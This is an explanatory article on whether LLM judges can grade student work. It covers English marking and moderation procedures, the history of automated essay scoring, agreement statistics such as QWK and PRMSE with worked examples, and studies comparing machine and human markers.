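# LLM judges and human markers: how far they agree on real student work, and what that means for grading

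## How student work is marked and what an LLM judge is

Marking means reading a student's work and giving it a mark, usually against written criteria. Teachers, examiners and teaching assistants do nearly all of it. Since 2023, schools and universities have had easy access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some are now trying them for marking essays, worked solutions and code. The method comes from AI research, where a model told to score or compare pieces of text is called an "LLM-as-a-judge", or LLM judge.

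Researchers now routinely use LLM judges in place of human ones. Does the evidence for this practice also justify letting an LLM decide a student's grade?

### From submission to final mark

A marker grading a history essay that counts towards a degree at an English university works from a rubric, which sets out the department's criteria and mark bands. Exam boards call this a mark scheme. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Joanna Williamson for Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, sorts mark schemes by the judgment they demand. An objective scheme gives the one correct answer. A points-based scheme lists elements that earn credit, and the marker counts how many the answer contains. Essays usually need a levels-based scheme, which describes several levels of performance. The marker decides which description fits best, then chooses an exact mark within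 that level's range. Some levels-based schemes describe qualities such as argument and use of evidence separately, while others combine them into one description per level.

This matters for machines because experts use their judgment at different points. They have done their thinking about a multiple-choice question by the time they finish the answer key, so any device that can detect a tick can do the marking. The marker of the history essay does much of the thinking while reading it.

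Universities differ in who marks an essay. Under the University of Bristol's *Marking, moderation and anonymity* rules, colleagues who share a large course may first mark the same few scripts, perhaps five, and agree on how to apply the criteria. One of them then marks each essay, normally without knowing who wrote it. Dissertations and final projects usually have a second marker, who doesn't see the first mark, and the two agree on a result. Bristol also asks for this double marking when the first marker is inexperienced or, in some cases, not an academic.

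Most other work that counts is moderated instead. A colleague reads a sample and judges the marking as a whole. The guideline is to sample at least eight pieces or a tenth of the total, whichever is greater, so on a large course most essays are read by only one person. The moderator can confirm the marks, propose adjusting all or some of them, or call for re-marking, but cannot change one student's mark in isolation.

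If the moderator cannot confirm the marks, a third marker reviews them, according to the chart in the University of Westminster's *Marking, Moderation and External Scrutiny* (2026). If the third marker cannot confirm them either, someone must re-mark all the work the first marker marked. An external examiner, an academic from another institution, also checks a sample. St Mary's University's *Marking and moderation* guidance says external examiners "do not act as another marker". At Bristol, a committee called the exam board makes the final decision on marks.

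The mark then determines the essay's class: fail, third, lower second, upper second or first. Near a boundary, a mark or two can change the class. The *UK Quality Code for Higher Education*, guidance from the sector's quality agency (the QAA), calls for a consistent and freely available policy on borderline cases.

A student who thinks that work marked 58 deserved a 62 will probably fail if they appeal on that basis alone. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, lists grounds for appeal in *What is an academic appeal?*, such as a procedural irregularity, bias, or circumstances that the examiners did not know about. Most universities bar challenges to academic judgment, which covers the quality of the work and the criteria used to mark it. Kingston University's *Academic Appeals (Taught)* regulations do not allow students to appeal because they think a mark is undeservedly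 low.

Marking works differently for GCSEs and A levels, the national exams that English pupils take at about 16 and 18. Exam boards typically split each script into separate questions, and an examiner marks many students' answers to the same one. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the main check on this marking. Senior examiners agree marks for a selection of answers in advance, and the board adds these "seeds", unannounced, to the answers each examiner marks on screen. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop marking and retrain. Boards do not routinely mark every script twice; Joanna Williamson notes that they do not consider it efficient or feasible in the time available.

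School grade boundaries also move. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains that boards set them after the exam, so that a harder paper does not lower students' grades. The boards use data on this year's and earlier candidates, along with senior examiners' reading of scripts near the likely boundary. A school can also ask for a review of marking, in which an independent reviewer looks for errors in the original marking and the mark can go up or down (Ofqual, *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results*, 2026). The school can then appeal formally to the board, and after that Ofqual will check only whether the board followed its own procedures.

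### What hangs on the mark

All these procedures exist for summative assessment, which records how far a student has met the criteria and normally counts towards a final result. Formative assessment, such as comments on a draft, is meant to help the student improve and may or may not include a mark.

The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* classifies an assessment as low-stakes or high-stakes according to the decision that someone makes from the result. Its example of high stakes is a school exit exam that determines whether a student receives a diploma. Summative work can also be low-stakes. Bristol, for instance, normally exempts a component from moderation if it contributes 10% or less of the unit mark. High-stakes grading is marking whose result affects a person's progress, qualification or opportunities. A student can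 ignore a model's poor advice on a draft, but may lose a university place if the model makes the same misjudgment in a final exam.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM is a very large neural network that works by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It has no separate mechanism for marking, so someone has to write a prompt that asks it to judge a text. In AI research that text usually comes from another model, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the usual aim as approximating human preferences among such responses. A teacher includes a student's essay in the prompt instead.

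*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a prompt used to mark Estonian ninth-grade exam essays. The prompt first tells the model to grade the essay using the rubric provided. It restricts the model to a single rubric category, scored from 0 to 3, and supplies summaries of the two texts the exam refers to. It then asks for the reasoning before the grade, in a fixed format, and ends with the essay. The essays came to 400,433 tokens, but marking them used 9,098,937 because the instructions had to be sent with the essays and each essay was submitted nine times.

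Many prompts also include a reference answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of LLM judges on mathematics, the judge scores one student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric. It has to spot missing steps and decide on partial credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks where the model's own knowledge may be unreliable. A history essay has no single right answer, so the judge has to rely more on the rubric.

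Most English exam scripts are handwritten, so they must be transcribed before an LLM judge that works on text can score them. Joanna Williamson points out that transcription software built on LLMs can "correct" what looks like a mistake or replace a word with a more common one, in which case the judge scores something the student did not write.

An LLM judge's output is text. With a typical template from the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, the judge writes step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10, which an ordinary program can then extract. The reasoning is optional. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of rubric-based judging, includes a prompt with several criteria and instructions to give one score per line without any explanation. Joanna Williamson cites research showing that the steps a model reports do not necessarily reflect the process that produced its answer.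 A judge's comment about thin evidence may therefore help a student revise, but it doesn't reliably explain why the essay got its mark.

### Scoring one piece and comparing two

Everything so far concerns pointwise scoring, in which the judge marks one piece of work at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two pieces and picks the better one or declares a tie. AI developers rely heavily on pairwise comparison because they often want to know which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

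The order of the two pieces can affect the result, an effect researchers call position bias. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Comparing every pair of essays from a class of 30 takes 435 comparisons, or 870 in both orders.

Scores are easy to turn into comparisons, since the piece with the higher score wins, but turning comparisons into marks takes an extra step. A teacher with a complete ranking of 30 essays would still not know how many deserve to pass. Someone has to tie the ranking to the mark scale, for instance by mixing in essays whose marks are already settled. Shibata and Miyamura's LCES (2025), which *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) cites, uses comparisons to score essays. But a grade judges one piece of work against a standard, so evidence that a model picks the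 better of two answers is only partial evidence that it can grade.

### Instructions, examples and extra training

The Estonian prompt is an example of zero-shot marking, in which the model gets instructions but no marked examples. A teacher can also include a few essays with their marks for the model to imitate. Instructions, rubrics and examples in a prompt affect only how the model responds to that prompt and do not change the model itself.

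Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer trains a general LLM further on answers that people have already marked, adjusting its internal parameters until its output closely matches their marks. Schools and universities often have no marked answers to a new question. English exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out beforehand. Zero-shot marking is attractive largely because it doesn't need marked answers, so one general model could in principle start marking any question the day the exam ends.

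### From punched cards to chatbots

Machine marking is about sixty years old. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He had taught high school English in the early 1950s, and recalled in *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) that, unlike the mathematics teachers, he had a box of papers to grade at weekends.

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page's account of the project, starts from a distinction that still holds. A "trin" is a quality that interests a human judge for its own sake, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" is something a computer can count that tends to accompany it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 measured 30 proxes, including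 essay length, number of commas and average word length. Multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order.

Later scoring engines followed the same plan with better measurements. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a course for testing specialists, describes automated scoring as "mimicking human scoring", in which developers collect human-marked answers, train an engine on them, and then use it to score new ones. Michael Williamson's *Validity of Automated Scoring* (2003, reprinted 2024) reported that the Educational Testing Service's e-rater was already scoring essays for the GMAT, the business school admissions test, and was used alongside one human rater on the GRE, the test for graduate admissions. Some American states later scored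 school tests by machine. Aull (2024) observes in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* that training engines on human scores relies on trust in human scorers, and an engine can reproduce their prejudices as well as their standards.

General models reached the wider public much later, and Ofqual dates widely accessible generative AI to 2023. Like e-rater, a chatbot with a rubric pasted in takes an essay and returns a score, but the two systems have little else in common. The table draws on Joanna Williamson's comparison.

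| | Engine using chosen text features | LLM fine-tuned on human marks | General LLM given a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs human-marked answers for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts can fully trace how a mark arose | Yes | No | No |
| Same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Builders of the marking system control its training data | Fully | Only the fine-tuning data | No |

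Fine-tuned LLMs (the middle column) belong with the scoring engines when we weigh the evidence, because they have been trained on human marks for a particular kind of task. This is true even though they may share their origins with a chatbot.

The long record of machine scoring in admissions tests is often used to reassure sceptical exam boards, but it offers little guidance on how a general chatbot will mark a 2,500-word argument about the causes of the First World War. It comes from engines that developers fitted to human marks, and the essays are mostly about 300 words long and scored more for the quality of the writing than for the content. Critics can also make the mistake of assuming that an engine's flaws apply to LLMs. Aull recounts the finding that writers could raise an engine's score by using long words and adding "however" here and there, but only a test of a prompted LLM can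 show whether that works on it too.

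## How agreement between two markers is measured

To test an LLM judge on student work, researchers compare its marks with a human marker's marks for the same essays, usually using one or two statistics. The choice of statistic matters because the same judge can do very well on one and very poorly on another.

Suppose a teacher marks ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Judge A ranks the essays in the same order as the teacher but scores each one mark higher. Judge B gives every essay a 3.

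| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither judge is fit to decide a grade as it stands. Subtracting one from each of Judge A's marks would correct them completely, but Judge B's marks contain no information about the essays.

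### Matches and gaps

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which both markers give the same mark. Judge A never matches the teacher, so it gets 0%. Judge B matches on the four essays that the teacher gave a 3, so it gets 40%. Adjacent agreement also counts essays on which the two marks differ slightly, usually by one. By this measure, Judge A gets 100% and Judge B gets 80%.

These percentages are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on the scale. A one-mark margin is small on a scale of 0 to 100 but large on a scale of 0 to 3, which the Estonian exam used for each rubric category. A judge that gave every Estonian essay a 2 in every category would be within one mark of the correct score except where that score was 0.

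Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two marks, ignoring direction. Judge A's MAE is 1. Judge B is two marks out on two essays, one mark out on four and right on the other four, so its MAE is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Judge B has the smaller error even though its marks give no information about the quality of the essays, because it always guesses the middle of the scale and most marks sit near there.

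Bias is the average of the machine mark minus the human mark. Judge A's bias is +1. Judge B adds marks to weak essays and takes them from strong ones, a pattern known as compression. These differences cancel out, so its bias is 0. A bias of 0 therefore doesn't rule out large errors in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale.

A bias of one mark matters more on a 6-point scale than on a 100-point scale. The standardised mean difference (SMD) accounts for this by dividing the bias by the standard deviation of the human marks, which measures how widely they spread. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates scoring engines, gives this formula. The teacher's marks average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 12. Dividing 12 by nine (one less than the number of essays) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.15,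 so Judge A's SMD is 1 / 1.15 = 0.87. Judge B's SMD is 0, which is misleading for the same reason that its bias of 0 is.

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Judge A's marks form a perfect rising line with the teacher's, so their correlation is 1. Judge B's correlation is undefined because its marks are all the same, and the formula divides by their spread, which is zero.

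If one marker adds the same number of marks to every essay, the correlation between the two markers doesn't change. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, argue that correlation is suited to judging whether a system ranks texts correctly, but not whether it gives them the right grade. In our example the correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 3 the teacher fails three essays and Judge A fails one, so two students pass who should not have.

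Spearman's version of the coefficient uses only the rank order of the marks, so it shares this weakness. It is also less dependable when many marks are tied, as they always are on a 6-point scale.

### Agreement beyond chance

Judge B's 40% exact agreement came from luck. Cohen's kappa is an attempt to subtract the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two markers would match if each handed out their usual mix of marks at random. The teacher gives a 3 to 40% of essays and Judge B gives a 3 to all of them, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Observed agreement is also 0.4, so kappa is 0. For Judge A, we multiply the two markers' shares of each mark and add the results: 0.2 × 0.1 for the 2s, 0.4 × 0.2 for the 3s, 0.2 × 0.4 for the 4s and 0.1 × 0.2 for the 5s. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2. Observed agreement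 is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25, which is worse than chance.

Plain kappa understates Judge A's agreement because it treats a miss of one mark and a miss of five as equally bad. It also depends on the share of essays each marker passes. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give an example in which a machine and a human each mark 100 essays as pass or fail and agree on 80 of them. If both pass half the essays, kappa is 0.6. If the human passes 80 and the machine 68, chance agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.61 and kappa falls to 0.49, though they still agree on 80 essays. In another of their examples, a system that agrees with the human 65% of the time has a kappa of 0, while one that agrees only 40% of the time has a kappa of 0.12.

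Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes account of the size of each miss, and it is the standard statistic in research on automated essay scoring. Call the two markers' marks X and Y. Then

QWK = 1 − E[(X − Y)²] / (σx² + σy² + (μx − μy)²)

E[(X − Y)²] is the average squared gap between the two marks, so a two-mark gap counts four times as much as a one-mark gap. The μs are the two markers' average marks. The σ²s are the variances, which measure spread as the average squared distance from the average (dividing this time by ten, not nine). The denominator is the average squared gap we would expect if each mark from one marker were paired with a random essay's mark from the other. QWK is 1 when the marks match perfectly and 0 when the actual average squared gap equals the one expected from random pairing.

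The teacher's marks have an average of 3 and a variance of 12 / 10 = 1.2. Judge A's have an average of 4 and the same variance, and every squared gap is 1:

QWK for Judge A = 1 − 1 / (1.2 + 1.2 + 1) = 1 − 1 / 3.4 = 0.71

Judge B's marks have an average of 3 and no variance. The squared gaps add up to 12, so they average 1.2:

QWK for Judge B = 1 − 1.2 / (1.2 + 0 + 0) = 0

So QWK ranks the two judges correctly, unlike exact agreement, MAE and bias, but it is much less useful for showing what is wrong with a judge. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes QWK as the correlation multiplied by a penalty for any difference in average or spread. For Judge A, the correlation is 1 and the penalty is 2.4 / 3.4, which gives a QWK of about 0.71. Another judge with the teacher's average and spread but a correlation of only 0.71 would get the same QWK. Its errors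 would be scattered unpredictably over the class, and no simple adjustment would remove them. Yannakoudakis and Cummins also cite evidence that QWK tends to rise with the number of points on the scale, so figures from a 4-point and a 20-point rubric aren't directly comparable.

The intraclass correlation, common in studies with several markers, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between essays rather than disagreement over the same essay. The simplest version uses double the variance of the essays' average marks (dividing by nine again) and half the average squared gap. For the teacher and Judge A, these are 2.67 and 0.5. The coefficient is their difference divided by their sum: (2.67 − 0.5) / (2.67 + 0.5) = 0.68. For Judge B, the same calculation gives 0.05.

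The intraclass correlation has several versions. One measures the reliability of the two markers' average rather than of a single mark, and gives 0.81 for Judge A. Another ignores constant differences between markers and gives a perfect 1. A reported "intraclass correlation of 0.81" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

| | Judge A (one mark too many) | Judge B (3 for everyone) |
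|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 40% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Bias | +1.0 | 0 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.87 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | Undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation (single mark) | 0.68 | 0.05 |

### The testing industry's rules of thumb

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), gives the most widely used limits for deciding whether machine scores agree well enough with human ones. QWK or correlation between machine and human should be at least 0.70. It should also be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers, a drop that the industry calls degradation. The SMD should be no more than 0.15.

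The reason for using 0.70 as a threshold is that its square is about a half. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), this means that roughly half the variance in scores is attributable to the scoring model and the rest to error. That is not obviously a demanding standard for an exam. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes 0.70 as the minimum for high-stakes testing, but calls the choice of kappa thresholds "rather arbitrary".

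Judge A gives no correct marks but still passes the 0.70 test. Whether it passes the degradation test depends on how closely the human markers agree. If two teachers reach a QWK of 0.80 with each other, Judge A's QWK is 0.09 lower and it passes. If they reach 0.85, it fails. Judge A clearly fails only the SMD test, with an SMD of 0.87 against a limit of 0.15. Judge B has a perfect SMD but a QWK of 0. A judge must meet all the limits, so a study that reports only a QWK above 0.70 has not shown that its judge does.

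### The same judge in a different class

Judge A's QWK also depends on how spread out the correct marks are in the class it is marking. In a class whose correct marks are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the variance is 0.4 and QWK is 1 − 1 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 1) = 0.44. In a class with two essays at each mark from 1 to 5, the variance is 2 and QWK is 1 − 1 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.80. The judge makes the same mistake on every essay in both classes, yet its QWK is far below the industry threshold in the first and comfortably above it in the second.

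Correlation has the same problem when errors are random. If a judge's marks equalled the teacher's plus a random error with a variance of 0.5, their correlation with the teacher's marks would be about 0.89 in the class with widely spread marks and 0.67 in the class with narrowly spread marks.

Specialists in educational and psychological measurement call this range restriction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strongly it can affect a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. Zhu simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its checklist verdicts wrong and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, so someone who mistook it for the judge's own reliability could have called the same judge useless or fairly good.

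National exams attract candidates of every standard, but a final-year seminar might have 20 students whose essays all deserve between 58 and 68. A judge that reached 0.80 on the national exam could fall well below that in the seminar without making larger errors. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the scored work alongside any reliability coefficient. For a department, MAE and bias in marks are often more useful, since Judge A has an MAE of 1 and a bias of +1 in every class.

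### Allowing for human error

Every calculation so far has treated the teacher's marks as the truth. Teachers make mistakes, though, so a judge that gives the right mark will sometimes count as wrong. Test theory handles this with the idea of a true score, the average mark an essay would get from an endless supply of suitable markers. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) estimates how well a machine predicts it:

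PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine mark and true score) / (variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means the machine does no better than giving everyone the average.

True scores can't be observed, but two independent human marks for each essay give a rough estimate of human error. If a second teacher marks the ten essays and differs from the first by one mark on four of them, the average squared gap between the teachers is 0.4. Both teachers contribute to that gap, so each has an error variance of half of it, 0.2. Subtracting this from the variance of the first teacher's marks, 1.2, leaves 1.0 for the true scores. If Judge C's average squared gap from the first teacher is 0.5, subtracting the teacher's error variance of 0.2 leaves 0.3. Judge C's PRMSE is then 1 − 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.70. Without the correction it would be 1 − 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.58.

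In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 simulated responses for which they knew the true scores. They compared one set of machine scores with many pairs of simulated human markers, some careful and some careless. Although the machine scores stayed the same, their correlation with a pair's average mark was 0.69 when the two markers agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct figure of 0.80.

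The same simulation shows a weakness in the degradation test, which is easier for a machine to pass when the human markers are careless. In every condition, the machine agreed with the humans better than the humans agreed with each other, by about 0.05 with the careful markers and 0.30 with the careless ones.

Uto explains that a machine can agree with the average of two human marks more closely than the markers agree with each other, without being superhuman, because averaging cancels some of the error in each mark. In one of Uto's simulations, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a marking error of about two marks, two human markers had a QWK of 0.68 with each other. A machine that always gave the true score had a QWK of 0.89 with their average. It could not reach 1 because the average still contained human error.

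PRMSE and QWK can also differ sharply. If we treat the teacher's marks as free of error, Judge A's PRMSE is 1 − 1 / 1.2 = 0.17, barely better than Judge B's 0. Casabianca and colleagues found a real test item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both well within the industry's limits, but a PRMSE of 0.25.

There is no settled threshold for PRMSE. To look for one, Casabianca and colleagues added noise to the machine scores on one question of an English test taken by 11,532 school pupils. In a shortened version of the test, that question carried 8.7% of the marks. With the original machine scores, which had a PRMSE of 0.99, about 1% of pupils were placed in a different proficiency level than under human scoring. When the noise had cut PRMSE to 0.46, about 10% were. A judge that marks a whole essay exam would have far more influence on results. Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible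 minimum, below which a testing programme would need other evidence to justify using the scores.

Loukina and colleagues recommend using the method with at least 1,000 double-marked responses, or perhaps 500 if the human markers agree fairly well. An exam board can collect that many, but a university course with 50 students can't. Ordinary moderation doesn't provide double-marked responses, because a moderator who reviews existing marks isn't producing independent ones. The method also assumes that human errors are random, so it cannot correct for a prejudice that all the markers share.

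### A judge's agreement with itself

Judge B is perfectly reliable, in the sense that it will give the same essays the same marks every time, but its marks are still useless. Consistency matters, because a judge that gives an essay a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday must have been wrong at least once, but it cannot establish that a mark is right.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the consistency and accuracy of two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of answers, but its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, and its scores were off by 28 points on average, usually too high. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score on 92.3% of answers, with a correlation of 0.340 and an average error of 19 points.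 The nine people agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain these results. The results show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, but they don't show how a leading model would mark a student's essay, because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak language model.

Running the same prompt again measures only the randomness in how a model picks its words. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes most of that randomness, which makes a judge look very consistent without improving its judgment. Zhu points out that repetition also can't show whether rewording the instructions would change the marks.

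Measuring a marker's accuracy requires correct marks to compare with. Zhu built 210 science answers from sentences that either made a point on a ten-point checklist or made a different point on the same topic, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked all the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180. On those, its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. It almost never rejected a point that was present, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing. With a pass mark of six out of ten, it made the right pass-or-fail decision 90% of the time. For a student near the pass mark, the pass-or-fail accuracy and the direction of the errors are more informative than the correlation.

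Errors can be harder to tolerate when they are consistent. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* notes that if a testing programme assigns human markers to answers at random, differences between two markers can be related to the kind of student only by chance. Differences between a machine and human markers, however, can be systematic. A harsh examiner affects only the students they mark, but a machine used for a whole cohort may mark the same kind of student wrongly every time.

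### Five quizzes and fourteen reports

In *LLM-as-a-Grader*, Byun, Rajwal and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on short-answer quizzes from an undergraduate course in computational linguistics. About 50 students took five quizzes. Each answer could score 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and was supposed to get full marks if it included one or two key ideas from the reference answer. Two doctoral students working as teaching assistants marked the answers, and GPT-4o marked them separately at temperature zero.

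The main result was a correlation of 0.98, but GPT-4o's mark for a whole quiz matched the assistants' mark exactly in only 55% of cases. GPT-4o's mark was lower in 38.8% of cases and higher in 6.2%.

| Quiz | Assistants' average | GPT-4o's average | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text processing | 1.934 | 1.853 | 0.123 | 0.62 |
| Language models | 2.180 | 2.076 | 0.104 | 0.94 |
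| Vector space models | 1.738 | 1.710 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
| Distributional semantics | 3.000 | 2.944 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| Contextual encoding | 2.704 | 2.694 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| All five together | 2.311 | 2.256 | 0.069 | 0.98 |

The correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the assistants' is 0.98 for all five quizzes together, higher than for any single quiz, where it ranges from 0.62 to 0.97. The pooled figure is higher partly because the quizzes had between 10 and 16 questions, and both GPT-4o and the assistants gave more points on quizzes with higher totals, which spread the marks out. The single-quiz correlations are the relevant ones for a student's standing, which depends on how well the judge separates students who took the same quiz.

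On the quiz about language models, GPT-4o marked much like Judge A, except that it was too strict rather than too generous. Its average mark was 0.104 below the assistants', and its mean absolute error was also 0.104, so practically all the marks that differed from theirs were lower. The correlation was still 0.94.

The 55% can also understate agreement, because it refers to quiz totals, and a total normally matches only when every answer in it does. If errors on separate answers were independent, a judge would need to agree on about 96% of answers to match 55% of the totals on a 14-question quiz. When the totals differed, the average gap was about 0.15 points, or one to two of the smallest scoring steps.

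Generous marking also makes high agreement easy to reach. The contextual encoding quiz had 14 questions worth 2.8 points in total, and the assistants' average mark was 2.704. A program that gave everyone full marks would have had a mean absolute error of 0.096. GPT-4o's error of 0.029 is clearly better, but 0.096 is a more sensible baseline than the whole scale.

The same caution applies to the 14 team project reports in the study. GPT-4o and the human marker both gave full marks to every abstract, conclusion and list of references. Judge B, which always gives the same mark, would have matched the human marker equally well on these sections if that mark were full marks. GPT-4o was clearly stricter on only two sections, the approach and the results. It gave the results an average of 1.75 out of 2, compared with the human marker's 1.96.

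The two assistants marked different answers, so the study could not measure how often they would agree with each other. The 55% therefore has no human benchmark. Two careful assistants might have matched on 90% of the totals, or on fewer than GPT-4o did.

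## How closely human markers agree, and how a machine is compared with them

Byun, Rajwal and Choi couldn't compare their two assistants with each other, but other researchers have compared independent marks for the same work. The agreement they found ranges from near-perfect to so weak that a judge could match it by giving everyone the same mark.

### Two markers, one essay

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies of university marking. Dracup (1997) compared first and second markers' marks on UK psychology degrees. The correlations between the two sets of marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units and were lower for optional ones, sometimes too low to distinguish from chance. Laming (1990) found correlations between 0.47 and 0.72 when pairs of markers blind-marked university exam answers.

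These correlations are easier to picture as marks. If two markers have the same average and spread, and the gaps between them follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

average gap = 0.80 × standard deviation of marks × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

The University of Nottingham assignments that Corsi and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 6.8 marks. With that spread, two markers whose marks correlate at 0.93 differ by about 2 marks on average. At 0.72 they differ by about 4, and at 0.47 by 5.6. Most degree classes are ten marks wide, so at the bottom of Dracup's range the choice of marker will often change an essay's class.

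The low figures for optional units may partly reflect range restriction, if those units attract small groups of similar students. But small numbers don't fully explain the low figures. Corsi and colleagues also cite research by Bloxham and others (2016) in which experienced assessors in the same department interpreted the same criteria differently.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from computing exams at a Saudi university. Two people independently marked the code of each of 570 students, and they had a reference solution and a detailed rubric for every question. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, or about 7% of the scale. Ten fixed pairs of markers shared the work, and the average difference ranged from 0.85 marks for the most consistent pair to 3.55 for the least consistent.

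### The chance of getting the "right" grade

Exam boards in England can measure marking on a much larger scale because they slip pre-marked answers, called seeds, into each examiner's work. In *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. For each question, they calculated how far examiners typically strayed from the "definitive" mark set by senior examiners. They then combined these errors across a whole qualification and worked out how often the combined error would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

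The probability of receiving the definitive grade, the one the senior examiners would have given, was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature, which was the least consistent. In every qualification, the probability of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95.

Single papers are graded less reliably than whole qualifications, because when papers are combined, a harsh mark on one can offset a generous mark on another. According to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, earlier Ofqual figures put the probability of a correct grade at just over 62% for a history paper, compared with more than 85% in physics, Spanish and French.

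The 2017 data are old, but Sherwood says in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published its grade figures by subject only once. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual maintained that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other systems. Rhead and colleagues based their comparison on six-mark questions, for which studies elsewhere had found exact agreement of 46% to 75%. Most subjects in England fell comfortably within that range, with geography near the bottom.

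An essay may deserve any of several marks, but the boards record only one as definitive, and the calculation treats all others as errors. A probability of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that examiners made a mistake on 48% of candidates. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for other legitimate marks would raise the probabilities. But a board that used only easy answers as seeds would make its marking look better than it was.

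### Why essays differ more than mathematics

Most mathematics questions carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer. According to research Williamson describes, examiners may only need to match a short answer against the mark scheme or scan it for a particular element. For an essay, they have to evaluate its meaning, structure and logic, using both the written criteria and their own sense of what work at each level looks like. Open questions also produce a much wider range of answers. Two history essays can both earn 24 out of 40, one for its argument and the other for its evidence, and reasonable examiners can disagree about which is better.

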